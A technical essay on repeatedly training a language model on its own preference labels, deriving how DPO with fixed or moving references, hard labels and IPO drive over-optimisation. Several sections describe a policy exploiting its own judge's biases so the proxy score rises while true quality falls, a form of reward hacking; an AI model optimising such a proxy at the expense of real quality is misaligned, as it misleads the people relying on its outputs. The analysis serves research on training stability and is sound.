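# Over-optimisation and distribution shift when a language model is repeatedly trained on its own preferences

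## How a model comes to be trained on its own preferences

Preference training comes late in a language model's development. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair marked, and adjusts the model to make the better response more likely and the other less likely. People used to do the marking, which is slow and expensive. The developer can also have the model judge its own responses, train it on those judgments, and repeat the process.

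A simplified pass might start with a prompt that asks why the sky is blue. The model writes four answers, which differ because it draws each word from a probability distribution. The same model then receives each answer with a grading rubric and scores it out of five. Suppose the scores are 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 2.3. The top and bottom answers become a pair, and the middle two are dropped. Once several thousand prompts have yielded pairs, a training step raises the probability of the high-scoring answers relative to the low-scoring ones. The updated model then writes new answers, grades them, and trains on the new grades. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied this procedure to Meta's Llama 2 70B, using 3,964 pairs that no person had labelled in the first pass.

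One such pass is called a round, and the pairs it produces are called self-labelled preferences. The policy, written π(y|x), is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

### From preferences to a reward

Researchers worked out the algebra of preference training for human labels, and it carries over unchanged when the labels come from the model. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

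P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these figures.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. It is normally a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. The developer fits it to a set of pairs by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the winner of the pair and y_l the loser. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method before 2023, the fitted reward model then scores fresh responses, and the developer trains the policy to maximise

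E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model before preference training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the divergence that results from drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This gives about 0.6 nats when n is 4 and about 10 nats when n is 60,000.

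The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto one or a few high-reward responses.

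This objective has an exact solution. Define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) as whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting for π_ref turns the objective into −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log Z(x). The policy does not appear in Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is π\* itself: the reference, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β.

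If one response has a reward 0.2 higher than another, the optimum multiplies the reference's odds in its favour by about 7 at β = 0.1 and by nearly 500 million at β = 0.01. Errors in r are exponentiated in the same way as real differences in quality. A response with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability at the optimum, whatever its reward.

### Direct preference optimisation and the implicit reward

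Direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs this solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so on substitution the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of π\* leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

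L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

This is the reward-model loss from above with r replaced by β log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward. Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. Rafailov and colleagues show that the step gives most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order, and very little to pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

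The implicit reward measures the change in a response's probability, so a response that has gone from one in a billion to one in a million has a higher implicit reward than one that has stayed at one in five. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on pairs of routes through a graph, where the winning route visits every node once and returns to its start. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the same model never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

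### Where self-made labels come from

Yuan and colleagues prompted the model to act as a judge, using a rubric that adds up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. People took no part in the round itself, but they had written the rubric, and the model had already trained on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. It had also trained on 1,630 worked examples of grading, which the researchers kept only where the grades reproduced a human ranking. For reasons like these, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) places self-trained judges on the boundary between human-grounded evaluation and reward that does not use it.

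A policy already trained with DPO can rank responses by its implicit reward, so it needs no grading prompt. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called DICE, which draws 16 responses to each prompt, computes the implicit reward of each, pairs the highest with the lowest, and runs DPO again. These labels favour whatever the pairs in the earlier DPO run favoured, good or bad. The earlier pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Chen and colleagues call human preference data. But when Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) followed the UltraFeedback protocol to label new pairs in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, the annotator was GPT-4, so the earlier pairs were at least partly based on another model's judgement.

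Labels can also come from agreement among the model's samples or from its confidence in them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues about a dozen such rewards. In majority voting, the model answers a mathematics problem many times, the most common final answer is treated as correct, and every response that reaches it gets a reward of 1. Confidence rewards instead use measures such as the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of its own response. These scores use no preference data, but people still influence them through the choice of questions, an answer format that a program can compare, and the earlier training that made the model more confident of some answers than others. Training on these rewards shifts probability towards responses that the model already favours, an effect called sharpening. The method assumes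 that confidence goes with correctness, so it helps where that is true and entrenches mistakes where it is not.

Papers use "self-reward" for different things, so a theorem about one kind does not necessarily apply to another. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses the term for a prompted judge, while *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses it for the log-probability of a response under the current policy, a confidence reward inside a DPO-style loss.

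The labels also disagree in practice. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds of self-rewarding, then compared the labels from its judge prompt with those from its implicit reward. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed between 49.5% and 52.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the labels from earlier rounds were inaccurate, or that the model's judging had not improved along with its answers. The result comes from one small model, and a stronger judge might do better. But it shows that we can't assume a model has a single set of preferences that either method would recover.

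### Three things that can shift

"Distribution shift" can mean several different things in this setting, and each can happen without the others.

As training proceeds, the policy moves away from the starting model, and the KL divergence between the current policy and the model before the first round measures how far. A fixed reference is the starting model in every round, so the penalty acts on this distance directly. Chen and colleagues instead use a moving reference, replacing π_ref with the latest policy after each round. The penalty then restrains each step, but the starting model no longer appears in the objective. Any policy that has learned something has moved, so distance alone does not show that the policy has got worse. Gao and colleagues point out that KL divergence can grow through changes that don't affect reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially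 while adding little KL divergence.

The responses also move outside the data the reward was trained on. This can be true before the policy has changed, if another model wrote the responses in the preference data. Lin and colleagues distinguish prompt shift, where the questions are new, from response shift, where the questions are familiar but the answers come from a different source. They trained explicit reward models and implicit rewards on the same pairs. Neither did better on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the explicit model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

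Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on surface wording. Raising the implicit reward of one response can fail to raise the reward of a paraphrase, or even lower it. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, though, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit one or better. Chen and colleagues also found an advantage for the implicit reward on 500 pairs that the policy itself had written, where it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, against 62.4% for an explicit reward model with the same training data. The implicit reward is therefore not always the less accurate of the two, and it may be most accurate on the policy's own responses. These results do not show whether it stays accurate in later rounds. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes the general point that agreement with labels on a static dataset does not establish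 reliable preferences over what a policy writes later.

Finally, the reward itself can change. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains. When the model is its own judge, updating the policy also changes the scoring. The same holds for a majority vote, because each new policy produces new votes, and for DICE, which scores responses by the ratio of the latest policy to the one before it. Yuan and colleagues want this coupling because a better model may also be a better judge. But in SPELL, a system described by Yang and colleagues, a verifier that learned only from its own majority votes could end up labelling every output correct. Checking the verifier's updates against questions with rule-checkable answers limited the drift.

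The set-up implies that scores from different rounds are not on a common scale, though none of these papers tests this directly. If the average self-assigned score rises from 4.0 in one round to 4.5 two rounds later, the answers may have improved, the judge may have become more lenient, or both may have happened.

### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A learned reward is such a measure. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the gold reward is the score that represents true quality in an experiment. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define it the same way in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and add that a proxy learned from few comparisons is more prone to over-optimisation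 than one learned from many.

Under this definition, the gold reward can rise by less than the proxy score without over-optimisation. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, which are both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses by proxy score then selects equally for gold reward and for noise, so the expected gold reward rises by half a point for each point of proxy score and never falls. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose and then fell, so noise of this simple kind cannot be the whole explanation.

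Over-optimisation is also distinct from collapse. A policy could settle on one phrasing of a correct answer, losing variety but not accuracy, or it could keep producing varied responses that all exploit the judge's biases.

Detecting over-optimisation requires a gold reward, which a self-labelling loop does not contain. The model's own score is a poor substitute because DPO trains the model to widen the implicit-reward gap between preferred and rejected responses, and tends to do so whether or not the preferred responses were better. Evidence must therefore come from theory or from experiments that add an outside standard of quality. When a model repeatedly labels its own responses and trains on those labels, how far does it move from where it began? Does quality by the outside standard keep pace with the model's own score, or does it fall while the score rises? How much does a KL penalty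 towards a fixed or moving reference change either answer?

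## What exact optimisation predicts when the implicit reward is fed back

The training loop can be solved exactly under three assumptions: each round finds the true optimum of its objective, the labels reflect the size of every reward gap, and the policy can give any probability to any response. Real training meets none of these assumptions. This section uses them to derive how a model changes when it trains on its own implicit reward. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of reference model.

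Write π_0 for the starting model and r for the reward behind the first set of preference pairs. By the solution given earlier, the first round of DPO gives

π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β),

where ∝ means equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor exp(r/β) is the tilt. A perfectly trained model's implicit reward, β log(π_1/π_0), is the reward that trained it, apart from a constant that cancels in every comparison. The second round therefore starts with the same r as the first.

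### A fixed reference stops after one round

In the second round the model labels new pairs with β log(π_1/π_0), and the penalty still applies to distance from π_0 with the same β. The optimum is

π_0 exp(log(π_1/π_0)) = π_1.

Further rounds leave the policy unchanged, whether r was a good reward or a bad one. The first round already found the best trade-off between r and distance from π_0, and the new labels add no information beyond r.

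The result holds only if β stays the same and the reward is a ratio to π_0. If the developer halves β for the second round, the optimum becomes π_0(π_1/π_0)², so the policy changes. A reward based on the log-probability alone, as in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, has no π_0 to cancel the π_0 factor in the optimum.

So if such a loop does improve a model under a fixed reference, the improvement comes from something the algebra leaves out. This might be outside data mixed into the rounds, labels that exaggerate the reward gaps, or the network generalising from one prompt to another.

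### A moving reference weakens the penalty every round

Now let the latest policy replace the reference after each round, as Chen and colleagues do in DICE. The second round has the same labels, but the penalty applies to distance from π_1:

π_2 ∝ π_1 · (π_1/π_0) = π_1²/π_0.

The first round changed the odds between any two responses by some factor, and the second round applies the same factor again. The implicit reward of π_2, measured against π_1, is once more r, so the third round applies it a third time. After t rounds

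π_t ∝ π_0 exp(t r/β).

This is the policy that a single round with a fixed reference would produce at a penalty of β/t. A developer who sets β to 0.1 and runs five rounds gets the same policy as one round at 0.02. As t grows, the policy concentrates all its probability on the response with the highest r among those to which π_0 gives nonzero probability.

The reward and the penalty can also use different baselines. Suppose the penalty's reference moves each round, but the developer keeps measuring the implicit reward against the starting model. Then each round's labels contain all the tilting so far, and the exponent doubles each round, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Four such rounds take the policy as far as eight ordinary rounds.

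A mixed reference lies between the fixed and moving ones. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses an update whose optimum is proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α) exp(A/β), where A is the advantage, a response's reward relative to a baseline for the prompt. If the underlying reward never changes, each round multiplies the accumulated coefficient on A/β by 1−α and adds 1. This coefficient approaches 1/α, so the policy settles at an effective penalty of αβ. The update reduces to the fixed reference when α is 1 and to the moving one when α is 0.

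| Penalty measured from | Implicit reward measured against | Exponent on the tilt, rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Latest policy | The policy before it | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Latest policy | Starting model | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Equal mixture of starting model and latest policy | The mixture used in the previous round | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 |

### Earlier statements of the result

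Most of this algebra is already in the literature, though usually for a reward that comes from outside the model. The algorithm in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) has a setting for which policy to use as the reference. Keeping the initial policy as the reference optimises the KL-regularised objective. Updating the reference every round limits the size of each step but optimises the reward with no overall KL penalty. They borrow the second option from mirror descent, an optimisation method that repeatedly takes a limited step from its current point.

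Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that with a constant reward, K exact rounds with a refreshed reference give the optimum at β/K. Their reward comes from a program that checks answers, so each round at least repeats that check. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a more general result in which the reward may differ between rounds and the implicit rewards of all the rounds add up in the exponent. Feeding back the implicit reward makes every term in that sum the same.

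The extrapolation π_1²/π_0 also appears in work on changing β after training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that the optimum at a penalty of β/λ is

π_0(π_1/π_0)^λ, up to rescaling.

Setting λ to 2 gives the second round of the loop. Liu and colleagues use the formula to avoid retraining. At each word they compute the two models' logits, the raw scores that become next-word probabilities, and combine them as λ times the trained model's logits plus (1−λ) times the reference's. This is an approximation because it rescales the probabilities at each word, whereas the exact formula rescales them once over whole responses. At λ = 1, a Zephyr 7B model clearly refused a request for help making a fake credit card. At λ = 10 it still replied with a warning, but some of the words ran together. Ten exact rounds of the loop would also give λ =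 10, but the word-by-word approximation may have caused some of the damage.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same formula during training to estimate how slightly larger and smaller values of β would affect each pair. *RLVF* (2024) derives a similar expression. With the log-ratio of two policies as the reward and the less favoured policy as the reference, the optimum reweights the reference by the policies' ratio raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5, this is again the square of the more favoured policy divided by the reference.

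Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, extrapolate the network's weights instead of its probabilities. They multiply the change in weights from the starting model to the trained one by a coefficient and add the result to the trained model. A coefficient of 1 would roughly correspond to a second round. For twelve public models they tried only coefficients between 0.1 and 0.5, and all twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's.

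In a controlled test, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 20% of a preference dataset, and it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 12.9%. Extrapolation raised this to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of a model trained on all the data. So going further in the direction of the first round can help substantially when that round stopped short. But extrapolation also amplifies accidental features of the first round, including, according to Zheng and colleagues, answer length. Among the public models, InternLM2 20B had the largest gain in raw win rate, 10.1 points, but it gained only 2.4 points after adjustment for length.

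### An example with three responses

A small example shows how the same procedure can help at first and do harm later. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with starting probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The tilt is 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 2 for C, so the model's reward ranks C first. The gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.2, so B is the best response. The model's reward correctly ranks A last but puts B and C in the wrong order.

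With a moving reference and exact optimisation, the policy after t rounds is proportional to (0.5, 0.3 × 1.5^t, 0.2 × 2^t).

| Round | A | B | C | Average proxy reward (units of β) | Average gold reward | KL from start (nats) | KL from previous round (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.26 | 0.340 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.333 | 0.296 | 0.34 | 0.393 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
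| 2 | 0.253 | 0.342 | 0.405 | 0.42 | 0.423 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.161 | 0.325 | 0.514 | 0.49 | 0.428 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.248 | 0.697 | 0.58 | 0.388 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.129 | 0.862 | 0.65 | 0.302 | 1.12 | 0.01 |

The proxy reward rises in every round. The gold reward rises for three rounds, then falls below its starting value by round 7. This is over-optimisation as defined earlier, and it happens even though the reward never changes. In the early rounds, most of the probability that C gains comes from A, which raises the gold reward. Once A has little probability left, C can gain only from B, which lowers the gold reward.

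Shu and colleagues show that the average of r rises along this path at a rate equal to its variance under the current policy, which is never negative. The same calculation for the gold reward gives its covariance with r. Gold reward therefore improves until the turning point, where the two rewards stop being positively correlated among the responses that the policy now produces. In the example, the covariance is positive at round 2 and slightly negative at round 3. A reward that correlates positively with the gold reward on the starting model's responses can stop doing so a few rounds later, because the mix of responses has changed.

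The KL columns show that no round moves the policy by more than about 0.04 nats, and the steps get smaller. The eight steps sum to 0.19 nats, but the policy ends 1.12 nats from where it started, which is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. A developer who tracked only the change in each round would see training settle down while the gold reward fell.

With a fixed reference, the policy would stay where it was after round 1, which avoids the decline but also gives up the better results at rounds 2 and 3. The developer could have reached round 3 in one step by using a fixed reference and a third of the β. Under exact optimisation, a moving reference only reaches policies that a fixed reference could reach with a smaller β. It lowers the effective penalty gradually, which is convenient if someone can tell when to stop, but here the proxy reward does not show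 when that is.

### Errors compound when the labels come from the last round

So far, every round has reproduced r perfectly. Suppose instead that each round's fitted reward differs from its labels by a small error that varies across responses. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the general problem in iterative DPO, where a policy affected by noisy preferences becomes the next reference and its bias passes into the next objective. We can use the algebra to work out how fast this happens when the model also produces the labels.

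If fresh labels come from outside in every round, then after t rounds the exponent contains t copies of r and one copy of each round's error. If the labels come from the previous round's implicit reward, each round's error becomes part of the labels in all later rounds. The exponent then contains t copies of r, t copies of the first error, t−1 copies of the second, and so on down to one copy of the last.

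If the errors are independent and equally large, then after eight rounds the signal is eight times its original size in both cases. With outside labels, the typical total error is about 2.8 times a single error, so it shrinks relative to the signal. With the model's own labels, it is about 14 times a single error, so it grows faster than the signal. Assuming independence is probably generous, since the same network fitting similar data is likely to make similar mistakes.

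A fixed reference does not remove this problem. The signal stays at its original size, but each round still copies the last round's errors and adds its own, so the total error after eight rounds is again about 2.8 times the error from a single round. The policy drifts around π_1 instead of staying at it. None of the papers above derives these figures for self-labelled rounds, but they follow from adding the exponents.

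He, Yuan and Gu prove a bound with the same trade-off for labels that come from outside the model. The gap between the trained policy and the best possible one has a part that shrinks with more rounds, and a statistical part that grows with the number of rounds and shrinks with the number of pairs in each. Their theorem assumes that a true reward generates new preferences in every round, so it does not cover a model that labels its own pairs.

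### Hard labels remove the limit within a round

The derivations above assumed soft labels, which record how strongly the labeller prefers one response. Most preference datasets record only which response won. For a single pair, let p be the recorded probability that the first response is better, and let h be the gap between the two log-ratios log(π/π_ref). The DPO loss for the pair is

−p log σ(βh) − (1−p) log σ(−βh).

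The loss is smallest where σ(βh) = p. If p is σ(reward gap), as in the Bradley–Terry model, then βh equals the reward gap and all the earlier results hold. If the first response is recorded as winning with certainty, p is 1 and the second term disappears. The remaining term keeps decreasing as h grows and never reaches a minimum, so the fitted reward gap has no upper limit and the losing response's probability goes to zero.

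Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this happens at any value of β. A larger β slows the approach to the limit but does not change the limit. They confirmed the argument on a toy problem with three responses and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top response for every β they tried.

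Small samples of human labels cause the same problem. If people prefer one response 80% of the time and three of them compare the pair, all three will agree about half the time, and the data will then show a 100% preference. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) similarly criticises DPO-style methods for treating labels as deterministic although human judgements vary. More human labels would correct the estimate because disagreements would eventually appear, but a model that always marks its higher-scoring response as the winner would label the pair the same way every time, so more of its labels would not help.

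In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the model's reward for C exceeds its reward for A by only 0.07, so the soft label for preferring C to A is 51.7%. A hard label rounds this up to 100%. If the model gives all three pairs hard labels and trains to convergence, C's probability rises to 1 and the gold reward falls to 0.2 in a single round. With soft labels and a moving reference, the policy would approach the same point only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

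A model that scores its own responses can use those scores to compute soft labels. DICE, for instance, has the scores but discards the size of the gap between winner and loser. One reason to discard it is that, under a fixed reference, exact soft labels would give the next round nothing to learn. Hard labels do change the policy, but the change reflects how the labels were recorded rather than any new information about quality.

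Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF with a separate reward model may suffer less. Labels with no uncertainty imply infinite rewards there too, but developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and gives moderate rewards that the KL penalty can counterbalance. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

### IPO gives each pair a finite target

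Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats a response from the sampling distribution, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a certain preference is worth only a limited departure from the reference. For recorded pairs, the loss is proportional to the average of

(h − 1/(2β))².

DPO with hard labels rewards any increase in h, whereas IPO sets a target for h and penalises overshooting it as much as falling short. With two responses, a uniform reference and one response always preferred, the optimal policy under IPO gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)). This is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO gives 100% in all three cases.

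IPO at β = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30 when applied to the example's three hard-labelled pairs, each counted once. The gold reward rises from 0.34 to 0.38, whereas DPO on the same labels ends at 0.2. But IPO is not safe at every β, since at β = 0.1 it gives C about 95% of the probability. β values are also not comparable between the two methods, because IPO weighs the penalty against a preference probability and DPO weighs it against a reward with no fixed scale.

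IPO also loses information about preference strength in exchange for stability. From single hard labels, it cannot distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one, so it gives both the same target. It also limits only the distance from the current reference, so if the reference moves and the labels for a pair stay the same, every round adds another 1/(2β) to the gap. In the two-response case at β = 1, the winner's probability rises from 62% after one round to 98% after eight. IPO addresses the problem of hard labels within a round, but the gap still accumulates across rounds unless the reference is fixed.

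### How real training differs

Training stops long before any gap becomes infinite. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO weights each pair during training by σ(−βh). This weight starts at 0.5 when the policy equals the reference, drops to 0.12 when βh reaches 2, and shrinks exponentially after that, falling below 0.01 at βh = 5. Each further unit of βh takes nearly three times as many steps as the one before, so the policy does diverge under hard labels, but slowly. In practice, how far it gets depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β, so early stopping provides much of the limit on divergence that the formula attributes to the penalty.

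Updating the reference interferes with this slowdown. When the latest policy becomes the reference, h returns to zero for every pair and the weight returns to 0.5, so the next round trains at full strength on distinctions that the policy has already learned. If the developer keeps the starting model as the reference and continues from the latest weights, h keeps its value and the weight stays small for pairs that the policy already separates widely. Early stopping therefore limits the change in each round with either reference, but it slows the total change only when the reference is fixed. Consistent with this, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated DPO amplified traits such as superstitious optimism when weights and reference carried over between cycles, and mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

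Finite data also leaves out most responses, and a pairwise loss fixes only the relative probabilities of responses that appear in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a case with three responses where the sampling distribution covers only two. Infinitely many policies then minimise the IPO loss, and they can put any amount of probability on the third response. So the claim that π_1 is the optimum under a fixed reference holds only if the labelled pairs cover every response the policy might produce. A second round that starts from different weights can end at a different minimum.

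Sampling also matters for rare responses. Suppose a response that the model's reward strongly favours has a probability of 0.1%. With 16 samples per prompt, it has a 1.6% chance of appearing in the first round. Shu and colleagues stress that extra passes over the same data cannot help if the response is missing from it. If each round multiplies the response's odds by e, about 2.7, then after five rounds its probability is 13%, and 16 fresh samples will include it about 89% of the time. Shu and colleagues count this as an advantage of refreshing the sampler, and I agree when a reliable checker assigns the rewards. When the model assigns its own rewards, however, responses it overrates also become easier to find, so an exploit that was too rare to affect the first round can dominate a later one.

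A language model cannot set the probability of each response separately, because all its responses depend on the same weights. Training it to favour one answer therefore changes the probabilities of many others, including answers to prompts outside the training set. This can help if the first round's pairs taught the model to prefer clear explanations and later rounds extend that preference to new subjects. But the change may also follow surface wording, as Razin and colleagues found for the implicit reward, and that can do harm. Exact optimisation accounts for neither effect. It predicts that self-labelling only repeats the first round's reward, so any real gains beyond that depend on how the network generalises.

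## Theorems on where self-rewarding converges

The algebra so far assumed that the underlying reward is fixed and that each round finds its exact optimum. Several papers drop one or both assumptions and prove where repeated self-training ends up. Two of them make the problem tractable by replacing the judge prompt with a much simpler score, the log-probability the model gives its own response.

### Sharpening towards the most likely response

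A model that trains only on its own outputs receives no new information, so it is not obvious why it should improve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the model holds knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. Training can do some of this search in advance, so that the model later produces the high-scoring response directly.

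Their self-reward is

r(x,y) = log π_0(y|x),

and y\*(x) is the response that maximises it. They call a trained model sharpened if it gives y\* a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. One half is a natural threshold. Greedy decoding picks the likeliest next token (a word or part of a word) at every step, and it always finds a response that has more than half the probability. Below one half it can fail. Suppose a model replies "Yes" and stops 40% of the time, and otherwise begins with "No" and splits evenly among three continuations. "Yes" is the likeliest response, but greedy decoding starts with "No" and ends at a response with a probability of 20%.

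Training can reinforce y\* only if y\* turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient,

C = E[1/π_0(y\*(x)|x)],

which is the average number of draws needed to see y\* once. They prove that, on the hardest problems, any method that only samples from the model and reads off probabilities needs at least about C log|Π|/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors in C and ε. Here Π is the set of models that training could produce, and log|Π| measures how rich that set is. A simple method comes close to this limit when δ is held constant: draw about C/ε responses to each prompt, keep the likeliest, and fine-tune on it.

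They also analyse a version of DPO that uses two responses per prompt. It fits the gap in β log(π/π_0) to the exact gap in log-probability under π_0, so the labels record how strong each preference is. The exact optimum is proportional to π_0^(1+1/β). This version also needs a margin condition, which requires y\* to be more probable than the runner-up by at least some fixed factor. If the two are nearly tied, average reward is almost the same whichever one the policy favours, so β has to be very small for the policy to clearly favour y\*. Keeping the most likely of many samples avoids this problem because it picks y\* whenever y\* appears, however small its lead.

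For long responses, C can be enormous. If no token ever has a probability above 90%, the probability of any particular response is at most about 1 in 38,000 for 100 tokens and 1 in 10²³ for 500 tokens. Huang and colleagues propose aiming for any response whose log-probability is close to the maximum, which requires much less coverage. They also propose adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses during training. For a simple class of models, this bonus makes the bound depend on the number of features instead of C.

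Huang and colleagues tested whether the most likely response is also a good one. They used seven models and six tasks, mostly mathematics, science and logic, and kept the most likely of 50 responses to each prompt. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the selected responses raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 19% over the original model's greedy answers. The gain was 2% on the easier GSM8K problems. They chose combinations that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run, so achieving these gains in practice would require knowing when to stop training.

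In some cases, drawing more samples made the selected answer worse. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most likely responses were short and left out the reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B was too weak for its probabilities to be a good guide to correctness.

### Repeating the step

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this analysis to T rounds. Each model's log-probability is the reward for the next round, and the latest policy is always the reference. The paper's central quantity is the policy condition number,

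κ_t = E[1/π_t(y_t\*(x)|x)],

where y_t\* is the likeliest response under the current policy. This is the coverage coefficient again, recomputed each round. It equals 1 when the model is certain of its response to every prompt and grows as the model spreads its probability more thinly.

The first theorem concerns a single round with n samples. On the hardest problems, the fraction of prompts on which the new model gives its own favourite response a probability of one half or less is at least of order

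(κ_0 log|Π|/n)^(1/2).

If κ_0 log|Π| is about as large as n, one round fails on a substantial fraction of prompts, whatever the algorithm. The second theorem gives an upper bound after T rounds. The fraction of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of order

(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ_0/(1+√(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

again ignoring logarithmic factors. The whole bound shrinks as 1/√n. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ_0, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper concludes that repetition overcomes a weak starting model, which a single round cannot do.

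This conclusion depends on the constants. The minimum confidence c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence, including the starting model, gives to its own favourite response on any prompt. It follows that κ_0 is at most 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, even after one round, and its disappearance can at most halve the bound. The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed,

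T ≳ log(cκ_0)/log(1+√(nc)),

has the logarithm of a number no greater than 1 on top, so any number of rounds satisfies it.

The term that remains also depends on the starting model. Under exact optimisation, each round raises the probability of the favourite, so c is the starting model's confidence on its least certain prompt. If the favourite is a 100-token response with a probability of 1 in 38,000, and γ is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the bound gives no useful guarantee until n reaches about 15 million, even with constants and logarithms ignored. The first round of Yuan and colleagues had fewer than 4,000 pairs. The paper does not make this argument, but it follows from the paper's definitions. The theorem gives a 1/√n rate for models that are already fairly confident, but it does not show that a poor start stops mattering.

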